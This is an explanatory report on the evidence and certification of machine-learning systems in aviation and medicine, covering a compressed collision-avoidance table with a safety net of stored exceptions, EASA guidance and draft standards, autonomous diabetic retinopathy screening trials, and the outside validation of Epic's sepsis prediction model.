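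Engineers can replace the table with a neural network trained to reproduce its answers, so that the aircraft carries only the network's parameters. But the network will get some entries wrong, and a wrong advisory could turn the aircraft towards the other aircraft instead of away from it.

### How a safety net works

A safety net corrects those errors by storing them. Christensen and colleagues built a version at the German Aerospace Center.

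1. Engineers train a network on the whole table.
2. They run the trained network on every entry and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. They store each entry that the network gets wrong, together with the correct advisory, in a list of exceptions.
4. In flight, the program rounds the current state to the nearest entry in the table and looks for it in the list. If the entry is there, the program issues the stored advisory. If not, it runs the network.

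The network's accuracy therefore affects the length of the list of exceptions but not the accuracy of the system. A network that got every entry wrong would still be safe to use, because the list would then contain the whole table.

Christensen and colleagues also trained and tested their networks on the same data, whereas the final test of the SMIRK pedestrian detector used human figures that were new to its network. Testing on the training data is normally a serious mistake in machine learning, but here the aim is to memorise the data, and after rounding there are no new examples.

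### The results

Christensen and colleagues used two simplified, open-source research systems, HCAS for horizontal advice and VCAS for vertical advice. HCAS has five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Its advice depends partly on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are closest. The researchers trained a separate network for each combination of five previous advisories and eight time values, 40 in all. Each network covers all 53,792 combinations of 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 relative headings. VCAS has nine advisories and nine much larger sub-tables, with one network for each sub-table.

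| | Horizontal (HCAS) | Vertical (VCAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The forty horizontal networks have 53,792 entries each, or 2,151,680 in total. They get about 0.35% of these wrong, which makes roughly 7,500 exceptions. At about 210 bytes each, the exceptions take up 1.5 MiB, close to the reported size.

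Networks that learned only which advisory came first typically left less than a tenth as many exceptions as networks that learned the scores of all the advisories, especially when the networks were small. Making the layers wider than 50 to 100 units brought little further benefit. The horizontal networks probably had trouble with angles, because −180° and 180° are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the numerical scale. Replacing each angle with its sine and cosine would remove this jump, but the researchers left that for later work.

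The final vertical networks were less accurate than the horizontal ones, even though the vertical system's median share of exceptions in the design trials was ten to a hundred times lower. A few poor networks among the nine could have pulled the average down, but the study reports only the average.

### Whether it saves memory

Christensen and colleagues compare both totals with the 4 GiB that ACAS X needs and report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for the horizontal system. However, the 4 GiB table covers far more states than the research tables they compressed.

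A fairer comparison is with the research tables themselves. A plain table can store one advisory per byte without storing the states, because each byte's position identifies its state. The horizontal table would then take about 2.1 MiB and the vertical one about 35 MiB. Both are smaller than the safety nets that replace them, and the 40 horizontal networks alone take up more space than the plain horizontal table. The original tables are larger because they hold a score for every advisory, but those scores aren't kept in the safety nets either.

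Christensen and colleagues calculate that each horizontal exception could be stored in 13 bytes instead of about 210, and each vertical one in 17 instead of about 280. They estimate that this would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than a table with one byte per entry, but not smaller than one that packed two advisories into each byte.

Compression is more likely to save memory with a larger table, since a network need not grow in proportion to the number of entries. The researchers estimate that covering the full range of conditions for ACAS Xu would take about 1.2 billion states for each sub-table. If a network still got 0.35% of them wrong, the 4.2 million exceptions would take up about 880 MB in the current format, more than the flight computer's entire memory. A compact format with two extra coordinates for the speeds of the aircraft would need 21 bytes per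 exception, or about 88 MB in total, compared with 1.2 GB for a plain table. But there would be many sub-tables, and nobody knows whether a small network could stay that accurate on a much more complicated one. Christensen and colleagues warn against treating the sizes they report as estimates for a real product. The study provides good evidence that a safety net can remove a network's errors, but its evidence that this would make ACAS X fit in the available memory is weak.

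Speed should be less of a problem. On a desktop processor, the horizontal system took about 20 microseconds to produce an advisory and the vertical one about 46. ACAS X needs only one advisory a second, which leaves a wide margin for an aircraft's slower computer.

### What the guarantee covers

The safety net is guaranteed to give the same advisory as the table at every point on the table's grid, but real aircraft are nearly always between grid points. The horizontal grid has a bearing every 9°, so at a distance of 13,000 feet, neighbouring points are about 2,000 feet apart. At the far edge of the grid, successive distances are 8,000 feet apart. The original systems interpolate between the scores of the surrounding points, whereas the safety net uses the advisory from the nearest point. Its output is predictable everywhere, but between grid points it may differ from the original system's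 advisory.

The research systems are also much simpler than the real ones. HCAS ignores altitude and assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds up to 600 knots. VCAS covers climbs and descents of up to 6,000 feet per minute, compared with 10,000 in the standard for ACAS Xa.

Agreement with the table also doesn't guarantee that aircraft will avoid collisions. If the designers' model of how aircraft move is wrong, the table will contain bad advice and the safety net will reproduce it exactly. Faulty position data would have a similar effect. The safety net only ensures that the network does not add to these problems. They exist without a neural network too, and conventional methods already deal with them.

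### Proofs that cover the space between points

Formal verification can cover the gaps between grid points by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a region. For example, engineers might want to prove that a collision avoidance network never advises a left turn when the other aircraft is close on the left.

This is possible because of how these networks calculate. Most use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to linear equations, and a solver can determine whether any input in the region breaks the rule. The number of on-off patterns makes this difficult. Each horizontal network has three layers of 100 units, which gives 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. A solver can rule out large groups of patterns at once, but in bad cases the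 work still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

Reluplex, a solver published in 2017, proved ten such properties of early networks for ACAS Xu. These guarantees held over continuous regions, but they fell far short of proving full agreement with a table. Christensen and colleagues also cite a 2023 comparison that found no verification tool able to both settle every case and handle large networks.

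In 2021, Damour and colleagues published an earlier safety net that used formal verification instead of a point-by-point check. They divided the possible states into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove, for each box, that every advisory the network could give inside it was consistent with the table. A fast tool first calculated outer limits on the network's outputs, and slower solvers handled the boxes where those limits were too loose to give an answer. They added any box without a proof to the list of exceptions. The result covers continuous regions, but only for the moment of closest approach and one pair of speeds, whereas the later study covers many more situations but proves less about each.

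### A camera that must find a runway

Both kinds of safety net need a complete set of correct answers, which doesn't exist for camera images. A greyscale image with a million pixels and 256 shades can take 256 to the power of a million forms, too many to label each one as containing a runway or not.

The FAA and the Swiss company Daedalean studied this kind of problem in a year-long project. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses a camera to guide small aircraft to a runway. It considers using the system to help a pilot and to land without one.

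The neural network is used only to find the runway in the picture and estimate its outline, along with how uncertain that estimate is. Conventional geometry then converts the outline into the aircraft's position relative to the runway, including distance, height and sideways offset. A filter combines the estimates from successive pictures to smooth out errors. This helps only if the errors vary from one picture to the next, so Balduzzi and colleagues also measured how long errors persisted.

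The collision avoidance system's inputs are a few numbers with known limits, so a simple range check is enough to show whether a state lies outside the table. Nobody can write such a check for unfamiliar pictures. The landing study uses an out-of-distribution detector, which scores how unfamiliar each picture is, and the study includes examples that the detector missed.

The hazard analysis covers lost guidance and wrong guidance separately, including cases where the system gives no warning of either. A pilot who knows the guidance is lost can land by eye or abandon the approach, but a pilot following wrong guidance may not notice until it is too late. The detector is therefore an important part of the safety argument.

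The team tested the system in a Cessna 182 in Florida in March 2021, with FAA researchers present. They flew 18 approaches on two flights, including some meant to test its robustness. The system recognised runways that were not in its training data as well as some that were, according to a Daedalean press release that AVweb (2022) published. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that it "performed well and failure cases were well understood". The flights showed that the idea works, but there were too few to show that the system was safe enough to land an aircraft without a pilot. By the 3/*r* rule, even 18 approaches without a failure would only rule out a failure rate above about one in six.

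More recent work has concentrated on the safety argument. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, studied a hypothetical system that would keep an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown, using cameras on the nose and both wings. The FAA sponsored the study, and most of the team came from GE Aerospace. They warn that existing certification standards may not be adequate for machine learning, and organise their argument around three "overarching properties" that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative:

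- *Intent:* the specification describes what the users need.
- *Correctness:* the product meets the specification in foreseeable conditions.
- *Innocuity:* anything in the product beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm.

This gives engineers a clear structure, but each claim still needs evidence. To show correctness, they have to say which conditions are foreseeable and show that the network works in them, the same problem as in the landing study. The networks for the three cameras may also make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same pictures. Paul and colleagues say their approach needs further work before it is robust and practical.

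### Europe's levels and the W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed guidance on approving learned software in aviation. Its 2024 concept paper, Issue 02, sorts applications by how much authority the software has.

- *Level 1:* the software provides information or suggests an action, and a person decides and acts.
- *Level 2:* the software can choose and carry out actions, while a person oversees it and can override it at any time.
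- *Level 3:* the software has full authority, either with a person monitoring remotely or with nobody involved.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) also listed a Level 0 for software that processes information without any link to a decision.

Aviation uses a separate scale, development assurance levels, for the harm a failure could cause. The levels run from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). A collision avoidance system that advises a pilot would be at Level 1 on the authority scale, since the pilot flies the manoeuvre, but bad advice could still be catastrophic.

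For now, EASA says it will accept components trained by supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, only at assurance level C or below. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the limit is level D. EASA says this is because it has little operational experience with its guidance and because there is still no agreed way to show compliance with some of the most demanding requirements. Engineers can often assign a part a lower assurance level if an independent part guards against its failure, but EASA does not allow this inside the unit that contains the learned model.

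This probably rules out a safety net for collision avoidance, at least at first. The network and its list of exceptions would belong to the same unit, so the network would have to meet the level for the whole function, which is likely to be above C. EASA's limit therefore seems to exclude a network whose every output engineers can check, but to allow camera systems whose outputs they can only sample, provided that a failure would do less harm. The limit is a reasonable start for a regulator with little experience, but one based on the quality of the evidence would treat the two cases differently. EASA plans to revisit its limit as experience grows.

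The guidance also sets out a W-shaped development process, which adds a second V for learning in the middle of the conventional V. Engineers first write requirements for the learned component and define its operational design domain. They then collect, label and check the data, choose a type of network and a way of measuring its performance, train the network, and verify the trained model on test data. Next, they convert the model into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer. The conversion can change the model's outputs, so they verify the model again before testing the whole system against its original requirements. Balduzzi and colleagues followed this process for the landing system, including an independent check of the data and the learning.

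As one of its objectives, EASA asks developers for a numerical limit on how much worse a model could perform on new data than on its training data. EASA acknowledges that the limits from statistical theory are often too loose to be useful for large networks. A safety net makes the objective easy to meet for the collision avoidance network, because every entry in the table has already been checked and the difference is zero. For a model that uses camera images, developers have to argue that their pictures represent the ones the camera will take in flight.

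### Rules and standards still in draft

EASA's concept papers are guidance, and its binding rules are not finished. It published its first proposal for them in November 2025, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. Comments on the first closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). The second proposal, which will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation, had not been published either.

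The guidance has meanwhile moved ahead of the rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 for consultation until August. The draft covers Level 3 applications and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics, has been writing an industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It is meant to fill a gap in existing standards, which expect engineers to trace each piece of code back to a requirement.

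The first edition of the standard will cover only supervised models that do not change in use, and only up to assurance level C, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. It will leave out cybersecurity and human factors. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its June 2026 publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026 and supporting material on how to apply it expected in mid-2027.

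### What has been certified

It is unclear whether any authority had certified a learned function for use in an aircraft by December 2026. EASA's September 2026 review of its own work lists guidance, proposed rules and research, but no approved product. It describes AI for assisting aircrew as something the industry is exploring. An approval could still exist, because EASA can apply its guidance to an individual project before the general rules are ready. Under the limits in Issue 02, a learned component approved this way would be at level C or below.

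Researchers have shown that some learned systems can fit into conventional certification processes at level C, though this research does not amount to approval to fly. Christensen and colleagues cite one such system, which recognises runway signs.

Dubois suggested in an undated article, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, that the first approvals might be for runway overrun alerts, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. An overrun alert warns pilots that they may not be able to stop before the end of the runway. It can work without machine learning, by calculating the stopping distance from the aircraft's speed, position and braking and comparing it with the remaining runway. Approval of a new overrun alert would therefore count as certification of a learned function only if the approved design contained a trained model.

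## Eye screening for diabetes without a doctor reading the image

Medical regulators acted on learned software earlier than aviation authorities, which were still drafting rules for it in 2026. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first device the FDA had authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image, according to Reuters' *U.S. FDA approves AI device to detect diabetic eye disease* (2018). Its maker now sells it as LumineticsCore (*Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, 2023).

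Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, causes more than 24,000 Americans to lose some or all of their sight each year. Treatment works best early, but *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of US patients with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. Many who miss these examinations do visit a family doctor. Family doctors usually can't read a retinal photograph, so IDx-DR was meant for use in their offices.

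### From camera to referral

An operator on the clinic's staff photographs each eye twice, once centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and once on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. An image-quality algorithm checks the focus, exposure, colour balance and field of view. If the pictures fail, the operator retakes them. In the trial, after three failed attempts, the operator gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and then had three more attempts.

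Pictures that pass go to a set of detectors, each trained to find one kind of lesion, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), haemorrhages or fatty deposits. Most are neural networks, and their training used over a million small patches of retinal images. A separate learned algorithm combines their outputs into a yes-or-no answer. Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore* describes the current product as giving an answer in less than a minute. Patients with a "detected" result are referred to an eye specialist, and those with "not detected" are tested again in 12 months.

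The program looks for "more than mild" retinopathy, which has an exact definition: level 35 or above on the severity scale eye researchers use, or swelling at the centre of the retina, in at least one eye. Each detector also has a job that a doctor could describe, so the design is closer to a written requirement than a single network trained to diagnose directly from the image, although the detectors' trained parameters are no easier to interpret.

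### Limits on its use

The FDA allowed the device only for adults with diagnosed diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Review of Optometry's *artificial intelligence takes on diabetic retinopathy* lists people who should not use it, including those with blurred vision, floaters, persistent vision loss, or a history of eye surgery, injections or laser treatment. Pregnant women should not use it either, because their retinopathy can progress very rapidly, as The Star's *US approves artificial-intelligence device for diabetic eye problems* (2018) explained. The people most at risk from a delay therefore go straight to a doctor.

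The 2018 authorisation covers one camera, the Topcon NW400. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the maker had to define in advance how large a change to the algorithm would have to be before it could affect safety or effectiveness. Any change that large needs a new submission to the FDA. The US rule for this type of device, in eCFR's *Title 21*, requires such a protocol, operator training, and tests of how results vary between users and cameras. According to Innolitics, a later update needed software checks and a usability study but no new clinical data.

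The device is designed to detect only one disease. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and 26 had signs associated with macular degeneration. The program gave 19 of these 37 patients a negative result. The label warns against relying on the device for either condition, but a patient who hears that the eye test found nothing may well skip the full examination.

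When the program can't produce a result, the clinic must retest or refer the patient. This matters because a bad picture can be a sign of eye disease. Cataracts cloud the pictures, and 10 of the 33 trial patients whose pictures failed the quality check had more than mild retinopathy.

The maker also accepts liability by contract in place of the clinician, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) calls "an innovative but exceptional arrangement". The arrangement makes sense here because a family doctor who can't read a retina can't catch the program's mistakes. However, a contract between a maker and a clinic doesn't bind the patient, and the clinic still has its own duties. The FDA expects physicians to review the results and advise patients on referral. A clinic that lost a positive result, or tested someone on the excluded list, would presumably struggle to shift liability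 to the maker.

### The pivotal trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people at ten primary care practices between January and July 2017. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. After each test, a certified photographer took wider, stereoscopic pictures and a depth scan of the same patient's retinas. Three expert readers then graded the photographs by majority vote. Neither the photographers nor the readers knew the program's result.

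Abràmoff's company, IDx, paid for the trial. To limit the company's influence, an outside firm locked the software before the first patient enrolled and kept IDx from accessing the software or the results until the data were final. The team also set its thresholds for sensitivity and specificity in advance, in discussion with the FDA. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears.

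| Measure | Threshold | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |
| Patients with usable images | 80% | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% |

The estimated sensitivity is above the 85% threshold, but its interval extends well below 85%, so the trial does not establish that the true sensitivity exceeds the threshold. The formal statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. The trial provides stronger evidence on specificity, because the whole interval lies above its threshold.

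The program missed 25 of 198 people with the disease, but it is reassuring that it flagged everyone at level 43 or above, including all 16 with the most advanced form. It also flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed a sight-threatening condition.

A nearly identical version of the program had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory data set. Sensitivity was ten points lower in the trial, partly because beginners took the pictures and patients were not selected for clear images. The trial was also a harder test because the experts' photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina as the program's. Earlier studies using the same severity scale had found that ophthalmologists looking directly into the eye caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, but those studies involved different patients, so the comparison is rough.

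Only 819 of the 892 people who completed the procedures had results from both the program and the experts. When Abràmoff and colleagues assumed, as a worst case, that the program was wrong about all 40 people without a complete expert grading, sensitivity fell to 80.7%. They report no significant racial difference between patients with and without full results, but Black patients made up 47% of the 73 without full results and 28% of the other 819. That difference would be significant in a simple two-group comparison. The trial found no effect of race on accuracy, but only among people whose images and gradings were usable.

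### What a positive result means

The chance that a positive result is correct depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. The overall prevalence in the trial, 23.8%, is higher than a typical clinic would see, because midway through the study the team began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases. Of the 500 patients recruited in the ordinary way, 97 (19.4%) had the disease.

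If 200 of 1,000 patients who get a result have more than mild retinopathy, the program would refer 174 of them and miss 26, based on the trial's sensitivity. Based on its specificity, the program would clear 726 of the other 800 and wrongly refer 74. About 70% of positive results and 97% of negative results would therefore be correct. Roughly another 41 people would get no result and also need referral, so specialists would see about 290 patients instead of 1,041.

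The first round of screening finds the most cases. Patients diagnosed in that round leave the screening group, so the disease is rarer among those who return.

| Share with the disease | Correctly referred | Missed | Referred without it | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 174 | 26 | 74 | 70% |
| 10% | 87 | 13 | 84 | 51% |
| 5% | 44 | 6 | 88 | 33% |

The lower rows are probably optimistic about misses, because new cases tend to be milder and the program is worst at mild ones.

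A false referral does little harm, unlike an emergency brake that fires for no reason and can cause a crash. It takes up a specialist's time, but the patient gets an examination that guidelines recommend every year anyway. A miss is worse, though retinopathy usually progresses slowly and the next annual test offers another chance to catch it. That second test would miss only about three of the 26 if errors were independent from year to year, but they probably aren't. When the maker tested 24 people ten times each, with different operators and cameras, 23 of them got the same result every time. A second test on the same day would therefore seldom correct a miss, and next year's test will help mainly if the disease has become more visible.

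### Google's system in Thai clinics

The trial supplied trained operators and eye drops, and its patients had agreed to a long visit. Google's system for the same disease was used in busier clinics. Over eight months, Google researcher Emma Beede and her colleagues regularly visited 11 clinics in Thailand, where they watched nurses work and interviewed them (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The system had already received European approval, in 2018 according to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*.

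Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away to be read, which could take ten weeks. Google's system could in principle answer within ten minutes, with over 90% accuracy. But it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. The model had been trained on high-quality scans, while the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

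When the system rejected a picture, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses resented this when they saw no sign of disease themselves, and some wasted time retaking or editing pictures. The images also had to go to a remote server, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that her clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

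The quality check rejected blurred pictures because they can hide lesions. Its designers had not allowed for how often this would happen or how burdensome the fallback would be. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a tension between the model's quality thresholds and the pictures that clinics with few resources can produce. During the study, the team changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed rejected images with the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

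The Thai and American rejection rates are not directly comparable, because the Thai rate is a share of images and the American rate is a share of patients after repeated attempts. In the American trial, more than a third of patients needed a retry and nearly a quarter needed eye drops, so the 96% figure depends on a clinic having time for both.

When the Thai system worked, nurses could tell patients about a positive result at once, and referrals went out sooner. In a larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, the system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients. A specialist also read every image as a safety measure, so the study is better evidence of the model's accuracy than of whether it can be used without a specialist.

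### Results since then

The largest follow-up, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), randomly sampled 4,537 patients from more than 600,000 whom Google's system had screened. Sensitivity for severe or worse retinopathy was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The system rated the severe cases it missed as moderate, so none counted as a clinically important miss. Several of the researchers work for Google, but makers should sample results after release, and Brant and colleagues recommend this for every such algorithm. The 97% is not comparable with the 87% from the IDx-DR trial, because severe disease is easier to spot.

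Other products vary widely in how often they raise false alarms. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading* (2025), a comparison of commercial systems partly funded by Britain's National Health Service, found high sensitivity for medium- and high-risk disease in a working screening service. But the systems wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of patients with no visible retinopathy, depending on the system. A system at the upper end would save human graders little work. The study concludes that performance was equitable across population groups, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that one vendor's false-positive rates differed by up to 44 percentage points between groups.

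*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) found a similar spread among algorithms tested for India's public clinics, with sensitivity from 59.7% to 97.7% and specificity from 14.3% to 96.0%. The algorithm with the best specificity caught only 68.3% of cases. Results for one product are a poor guide to another's performance, even when both read the same kind of photograph for the same disease.

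### Uptake and follow-up care

Use in the United States has grown slowly. The maker of LumineticsCore says more than 1,000 clinics use it, and American doctors have had a billing code for this kind of screening since 2021. But fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes had AI screening between 2019 and 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* (2025). Taking the pictures remains an obstacle. Temple University's primary care clinics had difficulty getting usable images, and the retina specialist Jennifer Lim, commenting on this, told MDedge that the difficulty with AI is implementing it.

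Clinics that adopt AI screening seem to test more people. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (2024) reports that at Johns Hopkins Medicine, the share of patients having an annual eye test rose by 7.6 percentage points more at sites that introduced the AI than at sites that didn't. Among Black patients, it rose by 12.2 points at the AI sites and fell slightly at the others. The study did not randomize which sites got the AI, so other differences between the sites may explain part of the gain.

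A test saves sight only if the patient then sees a specialist. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025) summarises a randomised trial in Rwanda that compared giving patients an AI result immediately with advising them later, after human grading. Of the patients who needed referral, 51.5% attended when told immediately and 39.6% when told later, a difference that was barely statistically significant. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) describes a US study in which 35.5% of the AI group had follow-up care within three months, against 12% of the comparison group.

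If 35.5% of the 174 correctly referred patients in the worked example saw a specialist within three months, 112 did not. That is more than four times the 26 patients the program missed. A clinic would probably prevent more vision loss by booking the specialist appointment before the patient leaves than by buying a slightly more accurate model.

### Other cameras, patients and diseases

Makers have since moved to cheaper, portable cameras. The company behind IDx-DR adapted its system to a handheld camera that takes one picture per eye, with lower contrast and less of the retina in view. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes the company's new trial of the adapted system at eight primary care sites. Running a new trial was the right response because the original evidence came from a different kind of picture.

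A competitor, AEYE-DS, is one of three systems cleared in the US for diabetic retinopathy, according to Retinal Physician's *ai screening for diabetic retinopathy*. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested it in three studies with more than 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. It also needs one image per eye, and AEYE Health reports in a press release, *AEYE-DS Clinical Trials Published* (2026), that 99% of results were usable on portable and tabletop cameras. Some of that gain may come from having half as many pictures that can fail.

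Extending autonomous screening to younger patients is harder. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) reports that in a randomised trial called ACCESS, autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye test to 100%. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, and the 2018 authorisation was based on adults aged 22 and over. In the IDx-DR trial, specificity was higher in people over 65, probably because younger retinas reflect more light and the program can mistake the reflections for fatty deposits. Children and teenagers might therefore get more false positives, but only a trial in that age group could settle this.

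The newest use of retinal screening is to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. *FDA Clears Retinal AI for Heart Disease* (Yesil, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the FDA had cleared Dr Noon CVD, a product from the company Mediwhale that makes this estimate from a retinal photograph. It works with standard cameras that many clinics already use for diabetic screening, so adoption could be quick. But a clinic would need years of records to notice that the estimates were wrong for its patients, because no examination can confirm a ten-year risk on the day. When IDx-DR flags a patient, by contrast, a specialist can look into the eye and check for the lesion.

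## Sepsis alerts and surgical navigation in hospitals

The maker of IDx-DR had to run a trial before it could sell its eye test. Two other medical products reached patients with much less independent testing. The Epic Sepsis Model is a warning score built into hospital record software. TruDi is a navigation system for sinus surgery, and its maker added machine learning about three years after launch.

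Both products only advise a clinician, which protects patients to the extent that the clinician can check the advice. A nurse can examine a patient whom the sepsis score flags, but a surgeon working deep inside a sinus may have few ways besides the navigation system to tell how close an artery is.

### A score every 15 minutes

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in US hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. But the early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many less dangerous illnesses.

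Epic Systems, whose record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model recalculates a risk score every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results and other data in the patient's record (MedCity News, 2021). It is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of machine learning model. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert. A lower threshold catches more cases but produces more false alarms.

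Epic trained its sepsis model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals had installed it by 2021.

### The test at Michigan

Karandeep Singh chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning at the University of Michigan's health system, which had a licence for Epic's sepsis prediction model but no independent evidence that it worked, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues published an outside validation. They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

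The Michigan team used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. The team found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

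At a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. It caught 843 cases of sepsis and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so even if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. If they responded to every alert, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have had to make 109 evaluations per case.

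Doctors had already spotted many of the cases that the model caught. Only 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom it caught had not received antibiotics within three hours of sepsis beginning. Across all its alerts, the model flagged 38 patients for each one whose treatment it might have sped up. Of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom it missed, 60% still got timely antibiotics, which leaves roughly 680 whom neither the model nor the doctors caught in time. The model therefore flagged only about one in five of the patients who most needed an alert.

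Singh attributed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to the training labels. Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. It had also set the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. So the model learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, although it was meant to help when they didn't. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, add that the first version used antibiotics as an input. A model with that input can score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis.

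### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model, and had picked a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. Epic told Jercich that a higher threshold would suit ordinary doctors and nurses (*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). It also said that hospitals might have missed the 183 patients without the model.

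The threshold argument is weak. Raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would also have missed even more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. The AUC covers all thresholds, so changing the threshold can't improve it. The argument about the 183 patients is better. If quicker treatment had saved even a few of them, many hospitals would accept 38 alerts for each of the 183. But a retrospective study can't show whether a busy nurse would have acted on the alert.

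Epic also cited a study of about 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. This result is more relevant than an AUC because it measures survival. However, the researchers compared patients before and after the hospital switched on the alerts, so other changes in care could explain the difference. They also identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, the kind of label that Singh had criticised.

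Singh said that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently, and that Epic's definition was not the one that mattered to patients. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

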